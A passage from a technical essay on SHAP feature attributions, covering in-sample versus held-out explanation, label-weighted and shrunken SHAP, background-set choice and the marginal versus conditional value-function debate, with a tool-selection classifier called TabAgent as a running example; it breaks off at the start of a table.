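For $n$ explained rows, the mean absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_j(x_i)|,$$

where $\phi_j(x_i)$ is the feature's attribution in row $i$. An analyst can also weight the rows. TabAgent counts every task equally. If it counted every row equally, a decision in Spotify would have more than five times the weight of a decision in SimpleNote, because Spotify has that many more candidate tools.

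Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling. Suppose half of all messages reach the spam filter at night, and arriving at night adds 0.1 to the score. The feature's attribution is then 0.05 for a night message and −0.05 for a day message. The signed average is zero, although the filter uses the feature for every message. The mean absolute value is 0.05.

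This cancellation happens for every feature, however complicated the classifier, if the explained rows also serve as the background set and absent features come from the background without regard to the known ones. Averaged over all explained rows, the value of a coalition $S$ is the mean score over all pairs of rows, where one row supplies the features in $S$ and the other supplies the rest. Swapping the two rows gives the average value of the complement, so a coalition and its complement have the same average value. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the values of coalitions and their complements, so each feature's Shapley values average to zero. A signed average over a whole dataset therefore shows only how the explained rows differ from the background. It is more informative for a subgroup, such as spam messages alone.

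Another option is to rank the features within each fold and average the ranks. Suppose feature A has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.60 in one fold and 0.10 in the other four, while feature B has 0.15 in all five. A has the larger average value, 0.20 against 0.15, but B has the better average rank because it ranks above A in four of the five folds. One unusual classifier can strongly affect the average value. Averaging ranks limits that effect but ignores how large the differences are. Publishing the values for all five folds lets readers see when the two methods disagree.

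### The case for explaining training rows

A classifier can memorise accidents in its training data in two ways, and holding out rows deals with only one of them. Suppose the spam filter also receives each message's serial number, which has nothing to do with spam, and learns two rules from it. One adds 0.3 to the score of message 4,017, a spam message that the other features failed to identify. The other adds 0.1 to the score of every message numbered above 5,000, because spam happened to be slightly more common among those messages in the training data.

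The exception for message 4,017 has a large effect on the attributions only when the analyst explains that message, which is a training row. The rule about numbers above 5,000 affects every message. If half the messages have such numbers, the rule contributes 0.05 or −0.05 to each attribution, whether or not the message was in the training data. Explaining held-out rows keeps exceptions for individual training rows out of the ranking, but leaves in accidental rules that also apply to new rows. This is the right result for someone who wants to know what the filter will use on future mail, because it will use the serial number in this way.

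In *OTCliM*, Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof (2025) compute SHAP values on the training data instead. Their boosted-tree models use weather data to estimate optical turbulence, the disturbance in the air that blurs light passing through it. They trained each model on one year of measurements from a weather station and tested it on the station's other years. One reason they give for explaining the training year is that SHAP explains a model's prediction, not the true value, so the attributions are most informative where the two are close. Predictions are usually closer to the true values on training rows. They also point out that in practice developers train the final model on all available data, which leaves only training rows to explain.

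The argument from closer fit is weak if the fit comes from memorisation, which does not show how a model treats new rows. The lack of held-out rows for a final model is a real difficulty, but an analyst can explain the model on new rows before anyone has labelled them, because SHAP needs only feature values and scores.

Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, measured how much the two practices can differ. They forecast US inflation three months ahead with random forests, which average many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows. For the in-sample values, they trained one forest on the full dataset and explained the same data. For the out-of-sample values, they trained a new forest each month on the data up to that point and explained only its next forecast. They did this once with economic figures as first published and once with figures that statistical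 agencies had since revised. These are the mean absolute SHAP values for four of the nine predictors, in percentage points of inflation:

| Predictor | First published, in-sample | First published, out-of-sample | Revised, in-sample | Revised, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current consumer price inflation | 0.761 | 0.834 | 0.331 | 0.223 |
| Payroll growth | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.600 | 0.214 |
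| Inflation by the PCE index, another price measure | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.546 | 0.778 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.012 | 0.072 |

With first-published figures, the Shapley value for unemployment was four times as large out of sample as in sample, and the value for payroll growth was half as large. With revised figures, the top predictor changed from payroll growth in sample to PCE inflation out of sample. However, the comparison changes the forests as well as the rows being explained. The monthly forests were trained on less data, some on only about five years. A cleaner test would compute Shapley values from each monthly forest for both its own training rows and its next forecast.

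Agyekum and Obese warn against reading in-sample SHAP values as estimates of how relevant a feature is for forecasting. The same warning applies to their out-of-sample values, because a feature can have a large effect on held-out forecasts that are worse than a naive guess. At this horizon, the forests' squared error was 24% to 28% higher than that of repeating the current inflation rate.

### SHAP does not use the labels

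KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP compute attributions from feature values and the trained classifier. Labels affect the attributions only through training, so flipping every label in the held-out fold would not change any attribution.

Molnar and colleagues generated 20 independent random features and a random target unrelated to any of them, then trained a boosted-tree model on a small sample. The best possible prediction was a constant, but the model fit accidental patterns in the sample. All the features it used had clearly positive mean absolute SHAP values. They also calculated permutation importance, which is how much the error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the test rows. By that measure, all 20 features were irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the model used the features but they didn't help it predict.

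Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, found the same pattern in real data. A random forest predicted which Titanic passengers survived from their age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID, which is just a number in the dataset, had a sizeable mean absolute SHAP value. It still had one when Loecher separated the rows each tree had trained on from its "out-of-bag" rows, the ones its random sample had missed, and looked only at the out-of-bag rows. The ID's permutation importance was not sizeable.

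*Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) returned to the example and reported that separating the rows helps but does not solve the problem. Scrambling the IDs barely changed their SHAP values, which suggests that the IDs carried no information. For the passenger with ID 42, the ID had the second-largest attribution of the four features, and ticket class had the smallest.

Features with many different values are especially prone to this. A tree can split passenger IDs at hundreds of points, some of which will match the training labels by chance, while a yes-or-no feature offers only one split. In simulations with 120 rows, Loecher generated a continuous feature and four categorical ones with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, all unrelated to the label. The continuous feature and those with many categories received the largest SHAP values. In TabAgent, this tendency could favour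 the prose fields, which the pipeline turns into many numbers, over the true-or-false flag `api_missing`.

Whether the passenger ID's importance is an error depends on the question. Loecher calls it a bias when someone uses SHAP to learn about relationships in the data, but a true effect when the aim is to understand the forest. The forest uses the ID even though the ID isn't useful for prediction. Computing attributions on held-out rows cannot distinguish use from usefulness unless the analysis also uses the held-out labels.

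### Bringing the labels back in

One remedy keeps the Shapley formula and changes the payoff. Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) in 2020. It divides the classifier's reduction in error among the features, where ordinary SHAP divides the score. The value of a coalition is

$$w(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell(v_i(\emptyset), y_i) - \ell(v_i(S), y_i)\bigr],$$

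where $v_i(S)$ is the expected score for row $i$ when only the features in $S$ are known, $y_i$ is the label, and $\ell$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The features' SAGE values sum to the total reduction in error compared with giving every row the same average score.

In the spam filter, arrival at night moves every score up or down by 0.05 regardless of the label, which adds $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the average squared error. The increase is the same whichever other features are known, so the feature's SAGE value is −0.0025. SAGE can therefore show that a feature does harm, which permutation importance does not reveal here because it is zero. However, Loecher tried the published SAGE code and found it extremely slow.

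Weighting by the label is simpler. In the 2020 paper, Loecher multiplied each signed SHAP value by the row's label, 0 or 1, before averaging, so only rows with label 1 contribute. A useful feature should raise the scores of these rows on average, while the positive and negative attributions of a noise feature should cancel.

Label weighting works only on held-out rows. Suppose 55% of the spam in the training data had serial numbers above 5,000. The filter's accidental rule about those numbers then has an average contribution of $0.55 \times 0.05 - 0.45 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ over the training spam, so it still looks useful. In held-out spam, about half the numbers are above 5,000, so the average is close to zero. On the Titanic data, label weighting removed the passenger ID's importance on the out-of-bag rows.

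Loecher's 2023 method, called shrinking, trains two forests on separate halves of the data and computes SHAP values for both on the same half, which is training data for one forest and new data for the other. For each feature, it regresses the out-of-sample SHAP values on the in-sample ones and multiplies the in-sample values by the fitted slope. The two forests should learn the same real patterns but different chance patterns. In a simulation where one feature out of five was informative, the in-sample values explained 91% of the variation in the out-of-sample values for that feature, and 5% or less for the others. Multiplying by the slope therefore leaves the SHAP values of informative features almost unchanged and shrinks those of uninformative features towards zero.

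The shrunken values no longer add up to the forest's score. Loecher offers an optional rescaling that restores the total for each row, but it transfers credit from the noise features to the others. The rescaled values can reflect the data better but describe the forest less accurately, because the forest did use the noise features.

Loecher tested several measures on 50 features, five of which affected the label. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen informative feature ranks above a randomly chosen uninformative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar simulation in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*.

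| Importance measure | Loecher, 100 repetitions | Zhu and colleagues, 5 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, training rows only | 0.56 | not reported |
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag rows only | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 | not reported |

Out-of-bag rows gave better results than ordinary SHAP in both simulations, so holding out data helps to identify useful features, even without labels. The evidence for shrinking is mixed. It was clearly the best method in Loecher's test but worse than ordinary SHAP in the later one, which had only five repetitions. The forests may also have differed. Loecher let the trees grow until a leaf could contain a single row, which encourages memorisation and gives shrinking more to correct, whereas Zhu and colleagues required at least five rows per leaf in their other experiments.

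Permutation importance did slightly worse than ordinary SHAP in Loecher's test, despite using the labels. The five informative features had weak effects, and a small rise in error is hard to distinguish from chance.

TabAgent ranks fields with ordinary SHAP, which doesn't use the task labels. The ranking can show that the classifier responds to a field on new tasks, but not that the field helps it pick the right tools. The paper's evidence for that has to come from the ablations, which measure performance against the labels.

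### How far the folds agree

Since each fold has its own classifier, the analyst can check whether the five feature rankings agree. Bouke and colleagues did this for three network-security datasets. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value in each held-out fold and calculated the Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) between every pair of folds. The average correlations for the three datasets were 0.94, 0.91 and 0.84.

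These figures are less reassuring than they look, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their rows, so the classifiers should resemble each other. The correlations also cover 48 to 90 features, and two rankings that long can correlate well just by agreeing on which features the classifier uses heavily and which it hardly uses. Among the 7 to 12 features that Bouke and colleagues designed themselves, the correlations were only 0.57 to 0.66, which they attribute partly to correlated features trading places. The relevant figure for the order of TabAgent's six leading features would be the agreement among those six.

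Agreement between folds does not show that the features will remain useful. On the dataset with a correlation of 0.91, the classifier detected 8% of Friday's attacks.

Repeating the whole cross-validation with new random folds gives a broader check, because each row gets several held-out explanations from different classifiers. Molnar and colleagues recommend repetition for measuring performance on small datasets. For attributions, it also lets the analyst average each row's signed values before taking absolute values. If all the explanations use the same background set, linearity makes this average the attribution for the average of those classifiers. Averaging partly cancels accidental patterns that only some of the classifiers learned. Patterns they all learned will remain, including accidental ones that run through the whole dataset, since every classifier trained on most of the same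 rows.

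## How the background set changes the attributions

An attribution is one feature's share of the difference between the classifier's score for a row and its average score over the background rows. Using different background rows therefore changes what the row's score is compared with.

In the three-feature example, the background was the single row (0,0,0), and the attributions for the explained row (1,1,1) were 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Suppose the background also contains (1,1,1). The average background score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves 0.4 to divide among the features instead of 0.8. Each coalition's value is now the average of two scores. For the coalition $\{a\}$, the perturbed rows are (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), which score 0.5 and 0.9, so the value is 0.7. The attributions become 0.25, 0.15 and 0. If (1,1,1) is the only background row, every perturbed row equals the explained row and all three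 attributions are zero.

| Background | Average score | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Changing the background set can change even the order of the features, although the classifier stays the same. For example, $b$ comes first when the background row already has $a$.

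### One comparison for each background row

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that the attributions for a background set are the average of the attributions for each of its rows alone. In the example, 0.25 is the average of 0.5 and 0. The result follows from linearity and holds for exact Shapley values computed with KernelSHAP's filling rule. A badly chosen background can hide a feature that the classifier uses, but unused features receive zero whatever the background.

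One way to hide a feature's influence is to fill the background set with rows that have the same value for that feature as the row being explained. Merrick and Taly describe a system that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are male and good at lifting. In their data, 50% of applicants are both, 40% are men who lift badly, and 10% are women who lift badly. When a man who lifts well is compared with the women, each feature gets half of his score of 1. When he is compared with the men who lift badly, lifting gets all of it, and when he is compared with men like himself, both features get zero. Averaged over all applicants, sex gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45, so an auditor could conclude that sex hardly matters, even though the rule treats the two features identically and the system never recommends a woman.

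A feature's effects relative to different background examples can also cancel. Suppose the spam filter scores a message with three links, and half the background messages have one link while the other half have five. Links add 0.2 to the score relative to the first half and subtract 0.2 relative to the second, so their attribution is zero. Mean absolute SHAP does not prevent this, because it takes absolute values only after averaging over the background.

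Merrick and Taly found that a feature can have a small average attribution even when it often has the largest attribution in comparisons with single background rows. In a boosted-tree model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals for one prediction of 210, but it had the largest attribution of the five features in over 60% of the comparisons. They recommend looking at how much the attributions vary across these comparisons and grouping background rows that give similar attributions. In an income model, education had an attribution of −0.01 for one person against the whole background, but −0.47 against a group that made up 2% of it.

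### Choosing what to compare with

| Background set | Question |
|---|---|
| One reference row | Why does this row score differently from that one? |
| Training rows | Why does it differ from the average case in the training data? |
| Held-out rows | Why does it differ from the average new case? |
| Rows from one class | Why does it differ from, say, the accepted applications? |
| Stratified sample | Why does it differ from the average of a population with a chosen mix? |
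| Cluster centres | Why does it differ from the average of a few summary rows? |

A single reference row is the easiest background to interpret if there is a natural one, but few real classifiers have an obvious candidate. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) explains a model that adds up four features, for the row (1, 2, 3, 4). Against a row of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10, they are about −3.9, −3.2, −2.3 and −0.9. Both sets of attributions are correct, but the order by absolute size reverses because the smallest value is the furthest from the average of the random rows.

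An analyst can also choose a reference row that excludes certain features from the explanation. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests explaining a loan refusal with a reference row that has the applicant's own age, since the applicant cannot change it. Age then receives an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can act on. The same reference row would be useless for checking whether the lender's model uses age, because age would receive zero either way.

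A background set drawn from one class suits questions about a particular decision. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a refused loan application a default risk of 0.28. When they compared the application with all others, the attributions for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each rounded to 0.00. When they compared it with accepted applications only, these rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. Someone who wants to know what separates this application from successful ones needs the attributions from the second comparison.

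Whether the background comes from training or held-out rows matters little if the folds are random, because both then come from the same population. It matters more when cases change over time. Suppose the spam filter adds 0.1 to a message's score for arriving at night, and half the training messages but all the new ones arrived at night. In every new message, arrival at night receives 0.05 if the background is the training messages and zero if it is the new messages, although the filter adds the same 0.1 in both cases.

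Replacing the whole dataset with a few cluster centres saves computation. The k-means algorithm divides the rows into groups and uses each group's average as its centre. This is harmless for a model that only adds up its features, but it can change the attributions when features interact. For example, the average of (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the three-feature formula accepts fractions, using that average as the only background row gives 0.275 for $a$ and 0.175 for $b$, instead of 0.25 and 0.15. With decision trees, an average can also fall on the other side of a split from most of the rows it represents.

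The evidence on using k-means cluster centres as the background set is mixed. For a random forest that predicts Californian house prices, Geada and colleagues obtained very similar attributions from 100 random rows, 100 cluster centres and all 16,512 training rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the top three features for each of 9,000 borrowers, using a decision tree that predicts serious payment problems. The top three differed from those for the full training set in 89% of comparisons with 100 cluster centres and 6% with 100 random rows. The cluster centres produced nearly the same results on every run, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the discrepancy.

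Another option is to use rows similar to the one being explained as the background set. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) reports that this reduced the variability of KernelSHAP attributions by 36% for a medical clinic. For a retail store, the reduction was statistically significant for only one of the explanation methods tested. Variability here means the spread of a feature's attributions across different anomalies, so a reduction does not show that the attributions are more accurate or that a second run would reproduce them. Using similar rows also changes what is being explained to why a reading is unusual for its circumstances.

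### What TabAgent's background compares

Levy and colleagues stratified their 1,000 background rows by dividing the data into groups, based on application and decile of the number of correct tools per task, and drawing a set number of rows from each group. The deciles ensure that the background includes tasks that need few tools and tasks that need many. When a task needs many tools, a larger share of the candidates is correct, so the classifier's average score is probably higher. A random sample with too many of these tasks would raise the average score that every explained row is compared with.

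Stratification reduces this kind of accident without changing the population the background represents, provided each group keeps its natural share of the rows. Giving each application an equal share would change that population, because SimpleNote, with its small catalogue of tools, would get much more weight than it has in the data. The application's name would then tend to receive smaller attributions in SimpleNote rows, since more of the background would share it. Levy and colleagues do not specify which shares they used.

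The deciles also depend on the task labels, because the number of correct tools comes from the successful runs, but the labels affect only which rows enter the background.

The background consists mostly of wrong tools, in many different situations, because stratifying by task does not balance correct and incorrect tools. On average, 3% to 20% of the candidates are correct, depending on the application, which is also what a random ordering would score on the paper's strictest measure. When the classifier gives a correct tool a high score, the attributions add up to the difference between that score and the low average score of the background.

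A shortlist, however, depends on how the tools within one decision rank against each other, so the natural background for explaining that ranking would be the other candidates in the same decision. For the blender return, these are the 65 other Amazon tools. They all have the same situation features as the explained row, so replacing one of those features with its background value changes nothing, and each would receive an attribution of exactly zero.

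The Shapley values of all ten features that Levy and colleagues name would therefore drop to zero, and the entire attribution would go to the features derived from the tools. The classifier could still be using the situation features to determine which tools suit the situation. The published ranking can help explain why a tool scores higher in a given situation than the average tool does in the average situation, but not why that tool was shortlisted over the other candidates.

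### How many background rows are enough

The background set is usually a sample from a larger population, so its size affects how closely the attributions match those for the whole population. The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 random training rows, and KernelSHAP displays a warning for larger samples because of the computing time.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, provided early evidence that 100 background rows can be too few. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and explained its scores for 13,476 hospital admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random background sets and compared the results. Their estimator, DeepExplainer, does not sample coalitions, so the background was the only source of variation. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,000 cut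 the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable, compared with the factor of ten predicted by the square-root rule.

The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking of the variables into quarters and measured how much each quarter overlapped between runs, where 1 means a quarter contained the same variables in every run.

| Background rows | Top quarter | Second | Third | Bottom quarter |
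|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The middle ranks were the least stable. This is partly due to the measure, because a variable can leave a middle quarter in two directions but the top or bottom quarter in only one. The exact order within the quarters varied considerably even with 1,000 rows. The study covers one dataset and one network.

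Hwang and colleagues studied explanations of individual predictions instead of overall rankings. They ran KernelSHAP five times per borrower on the payment data, each time with 100 new random background rows. With ten features, KernelSHAP could evaluate all 1,024 coalitions, so again only the background varied. For a neural network, the top feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. Selecting the 100 rows to resemble the full dataset reduced this to 32%. On two smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% of runs. The attributions in the payment data were often small and close together, so slight changes could reorder them.

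Increasing the background set until the results stop changing is a weak test of whether it is large enough. By the square-root rule, going from 150 rows to 200 would reduce the error by only 13%, so the results might barely move even if the error is still large. If the larger sample contains the smaller one, the two also share 150 rows, so their results should be similar anyway. Drawing several separate samples of 200 would show the remaining error more clearly.

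Merrick and Taly offer a cheaper method, which uses the spread of the comparisons with single background rows. For $N$ randomly drawn background rows, the 95% confidence interval for a feature's attribution is

$$\bar\phi_j \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\bar\phi_j$ is the average of the single-row attributions and $s_j$ is their standard deviation. With 100 background rows, the interval for the hour of the day in the bicycle example ran from −36 to 15 rentals. With the full test set, it ran from 0 to 5. KernelSHAP already scores every perturbed row separately, so an analyst could run one regression per background row without any extra model calls. If all the regressions use the same sampled coalitions, the interval leaves out coalition sampling error, which Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, identify as a source of instability in its own right.

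The formula also assumes that the background rows are independent, but TabAgent's may not be. AppWorld has 341 shortlisting tasks in the paper's error analysis, or about 68 per fold. If the 1,000 background rows come from the test fold, each task supplies about 15 of them on average, and rows from the same decision have identical situation features. The sample may therefore carry much less information about the top-ranked features than 1,000 independent rows would.

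Explaining more rows does not make up for a poor background sample. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) found that rankings were stable even with few explained rows, but that finding concerns the number of rows explained, not the background sample. Suppose 20% of all messages arrive at night, but 30% of those in a small background sample do. The spam filter's mean absolute SHAP value for arrival at night is then 0.038 instead of 0.032, however many messages the analyst explains, because they are all compared with the same sample.

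### When more rows do not help

A larger background sample brings the attributions closer to those for the population it comes from, but it does not help if that population is wrong for the question. In the loan example, the attribution for the debt-to-income ratio was 0.00 with one background and 0.03 with the other. Sampling error cannot account for that difference, because the confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007 with either background.

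In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) examines a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Lu replaced absent words with randomly drawn ones, but "plot" and "but" had misleading ranks in most cases, even with more draws. Lu's explanation is that the replacement words can themselves raise or lower the score, so they are not a neutral baseline. The example depends on accepting Lu's reference ranking, which researchers proposed and Lu then selected with a quantitative test. It is still relevant to TabAgent's prose features because, if KernelSHAP replaces a progress summary with one from another task, the attribution measures the difference between the two summaries, and adding background rows only averages over more such differences.

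## Which perturbed rows are allowed, and why it matters

KernelSHAP's perturbed rows mix values from the explained row and a background row. Each value has occurred in the data, but the combination may be impossible. The classifier still scores it, and that score affects the attributions as much as any other.

### Rows that cannot occur

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a table whose third column is always the product of the first two, such as the width, height and area of a window. To find the value of the coalition of width and height, KernelSHAP keeps both and copies the area from background rows. A window 3 metres wide and 2 metres high might then have an area of 1 or 10 square metres. No such row appeared in the training data, so the classifier had no chance to learn a sensible score for it. Kumar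 and colleagues object that these scores change the explanation even though they may have nothing to do with how the model treats real cases.

Limiting each column to its observed range does not rule out impossible combinations. An area of 10 square metres is ordinary, but it is impossible for a window of 3 by 2. TabAgent's limits on perturbed rows have this weakness because they apply to one column at a time. They exclude a step number higher than any in the training folds, but allow a row where the application is Spotify, Next Action is an Amazon order and the progress summary describes a search for a note.

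TabAgent's resampling could produce impossible combinations that ordinary KernelSHAP would not. KernelSHAP copies all the absent features from the same background row, so they fit each other even if they don't fit the features that were kept. If Levy and colleagues drew each categorical feature separately from its overall frequencies, the absent features might not fit each other either.

The attributions for the three-feature classifier, with the score $0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab$, can depend on impossible rows. Suppose that only the rows (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) ever occur, and that both are in the background set. The attributions for (1,1,1) are then 0.25 for $a$, 0.15 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, as before. Six of the 16 perturbed rows behind these numbers cannot occur. One of them is (1,0,0), which passes every single-column test because each column contains both 0 and 1.

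A second classifier with the score $0.1 + 0.8b$ gives the two real rows the same scores as the first, 0.1 and 0.9, so no test on real data can distinguish the two classifiers. Yet the attributions change to 0 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, only because the classifiers give different scores to rows that never occur.

These attributions are right about use, since the second classifier does ignore $a$. But training does not constrain a classifier's scores for impossible rows, so those scores can be accidental. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a model matches the true function on all real data, and so makes no test errors, but differs from it elsewhere. The model's Shapley values can then be very different from those of the true function. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can also build models whose attributions hide the features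 the models use.

### The conditional value function

One response is to draw the absent features only from values that fit the known ones. For an explained row $x$ and a coalition $S$, the two options are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The marginal value function draws them from the background set without regard to the known features. The conditional value function draws them from their distribution given the known features. If known and absent features are independent, the two are equal.

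Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP with the conditional form, but KernelSHAP estimates the marginal form, which is much easier to compute. The best-known version of TreeSHAP is meant to estimate the conditional form, but Jullum and colleagues warn that its estimates are often severely biased.

In the example, knowing any one feature reveals the other two. The empty coalition has a value of 0.5, the average of the two real scores, and every other coalition has a value of 0.9. Whichever feature joins first adds 0.4, and the others add nothing. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.133.

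| Score | Value function | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab$ | Marginal | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| $0.1 + 0.8b$ | Marginal | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Either | Conditional | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The conditional attributions no longer depend on impossible rows, but $c$ now gets as much credit as the other features. Neither classifier uses $c$, but it gets credit because the values of features they do use can be inferred from it.

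### The case for the marginal form

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake to credit an input the model ignores. Their example is a model that outputs its first input and ignores the second. If the two inputs are always equal and each is 0 or 1 half the time, the conditional form of Shapley values gives the ignored input an attribution of 0.25 or −0.25.

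They argue from causality, separating the real properties of a person or object from the numbers fed into the program. In the world, age may influence income. Inside the program, the inputs are only causes of the output, and one can be changed without changing the others. Finding out what an input does therefore means setting it to a value and letting the others vary as they do in the data, regardless of that value, which is what the marginal form does. On this view, an impossible row is a legitimate experiment on the program. They conclude that KernelSHAP's supposed approximation is the right quantity, and that trying to "improve" it by estimating conditional distributions is misguided.

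Their numerical evidence adds little to this argument. They compared both forms with a target for linear models, each feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. The marginal form came closer on both simulated data and smartphone motion data, but it was almost certain to, because for a linear model that target is exactly the marginal Shapley value.

Rows that do not occur in the real data also have a practical use. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) studies when a small average SHAP value justifies dropping a feature. Its guarantee for KernelSHAP requires running the method on a dataset with scrambled columns, which contains many combinations of feature values that the original data lack.

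### The case for the conditional form

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to dependent features and reported more accurate approximations to the true Shapley values. By "true" they mean conditional, so their comparison assumes that conditional values are the right ones. The comparison by Janzing and colleagues also assumes its own conclusion.

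Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer a test that builds in the answer less directly. They generated points with 20 readings each. In a normal point, all the readings are near 0 or all are near 1. In an outlier, the first five are near one of these values and the last fifteen are near the other. A random-forest-like detector separated normal points from outliers perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five readings received the five largest attributions.

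The marginal form failed in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional form failed far less often. The marginal form failed because combining a normal point near 0 with a normal point near 1 produces an outlier, which is what the method was supposed to explain. Few people who asked why a point was unusual would want to hear about the other fifteen readings, though a defender of the marginal form could argue that the detector's score also depends on them, since a mismatch has two sides.

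Their second argument concerns sensitive features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to respond less to the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values for sex were similar for the two networks, presumably because other columns carried enough information about sex to take its place. The marginal value correctly shows whether the network uses the sex column, but the conditional value is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still correlate with sex.

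The third argument is that, for a classifier that estimates the probability of each label perfectly, conditional attributions measure how informative the features are about the label, whatever the classifier does internally. This is because the conditional value of a coalition is then the probability of the label given only the features in that coalition.

Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use, predicting from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had ever taken LSD. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of the answers, and used the Shapley formula to divide the gain in accuracy among the answers. The resulting values closely matched the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten answers.

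A conditional ranking therefore comes closer to measuring what experts judge when they rate features as useful. But the closer it comes, the less it shows about which columns this classifier uses.

### What the dispute turns on

Chen and colleagues, who contrasted the loan applicant with the cancer biologist, tested each form on the purpose they thought it suited. For the applicant, they trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each person's features by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was guaranteed, because replacing a feature with its average in a linear model removes exactly its marginal attribution. The test therefore does more to explain what marginal values mean for an applicant than to show that they are better.

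To test the biologist's case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. But marginal values did about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So even someone who wants attributions that are true to the data may do better to change the model than the value function.

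Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because the marginal form uses impossible rows, while conditional attributions depend on which columns the analyst includes. In the spam filter example, links and underlined phrases are always equal in number, so the conditional form splits the credit for links equally between them. If the analyst leaves out the underlining column, which the filter ignores, links get all the credit again, even though the filter has not changed. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data, where body mass index received credit for the predictions of a mortality model that did not include it, and the other features received less.

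Better estimates cannot remove this conflict, because the two classifiers in the table give the same score to every row that can occur. A method that evaluates only such rows must therefore give both classifiers the same attributions, and cannot reveal that one of them ignores $a$. To learn which of two inseparable features a classifier uses, we have to separate them artificially. This favours the marginal form for checking what a classifier uses, although some of the responses it measures may be to inputs that the classifier will never receive.

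### Ways to keep perturbed rows realistic

An analyst who wants realistic rows needs a way to decide which values fit together. Each coalition has its own conditional distribution, so there are thousands to estimate for TabAgent's 13 fields. Jullum and colleagues' shapr software offers several ways to estimate these distributions. The last three methods in the table come from other work.

| Method | How it handles absent features | What it assumes |
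|---|---|---|
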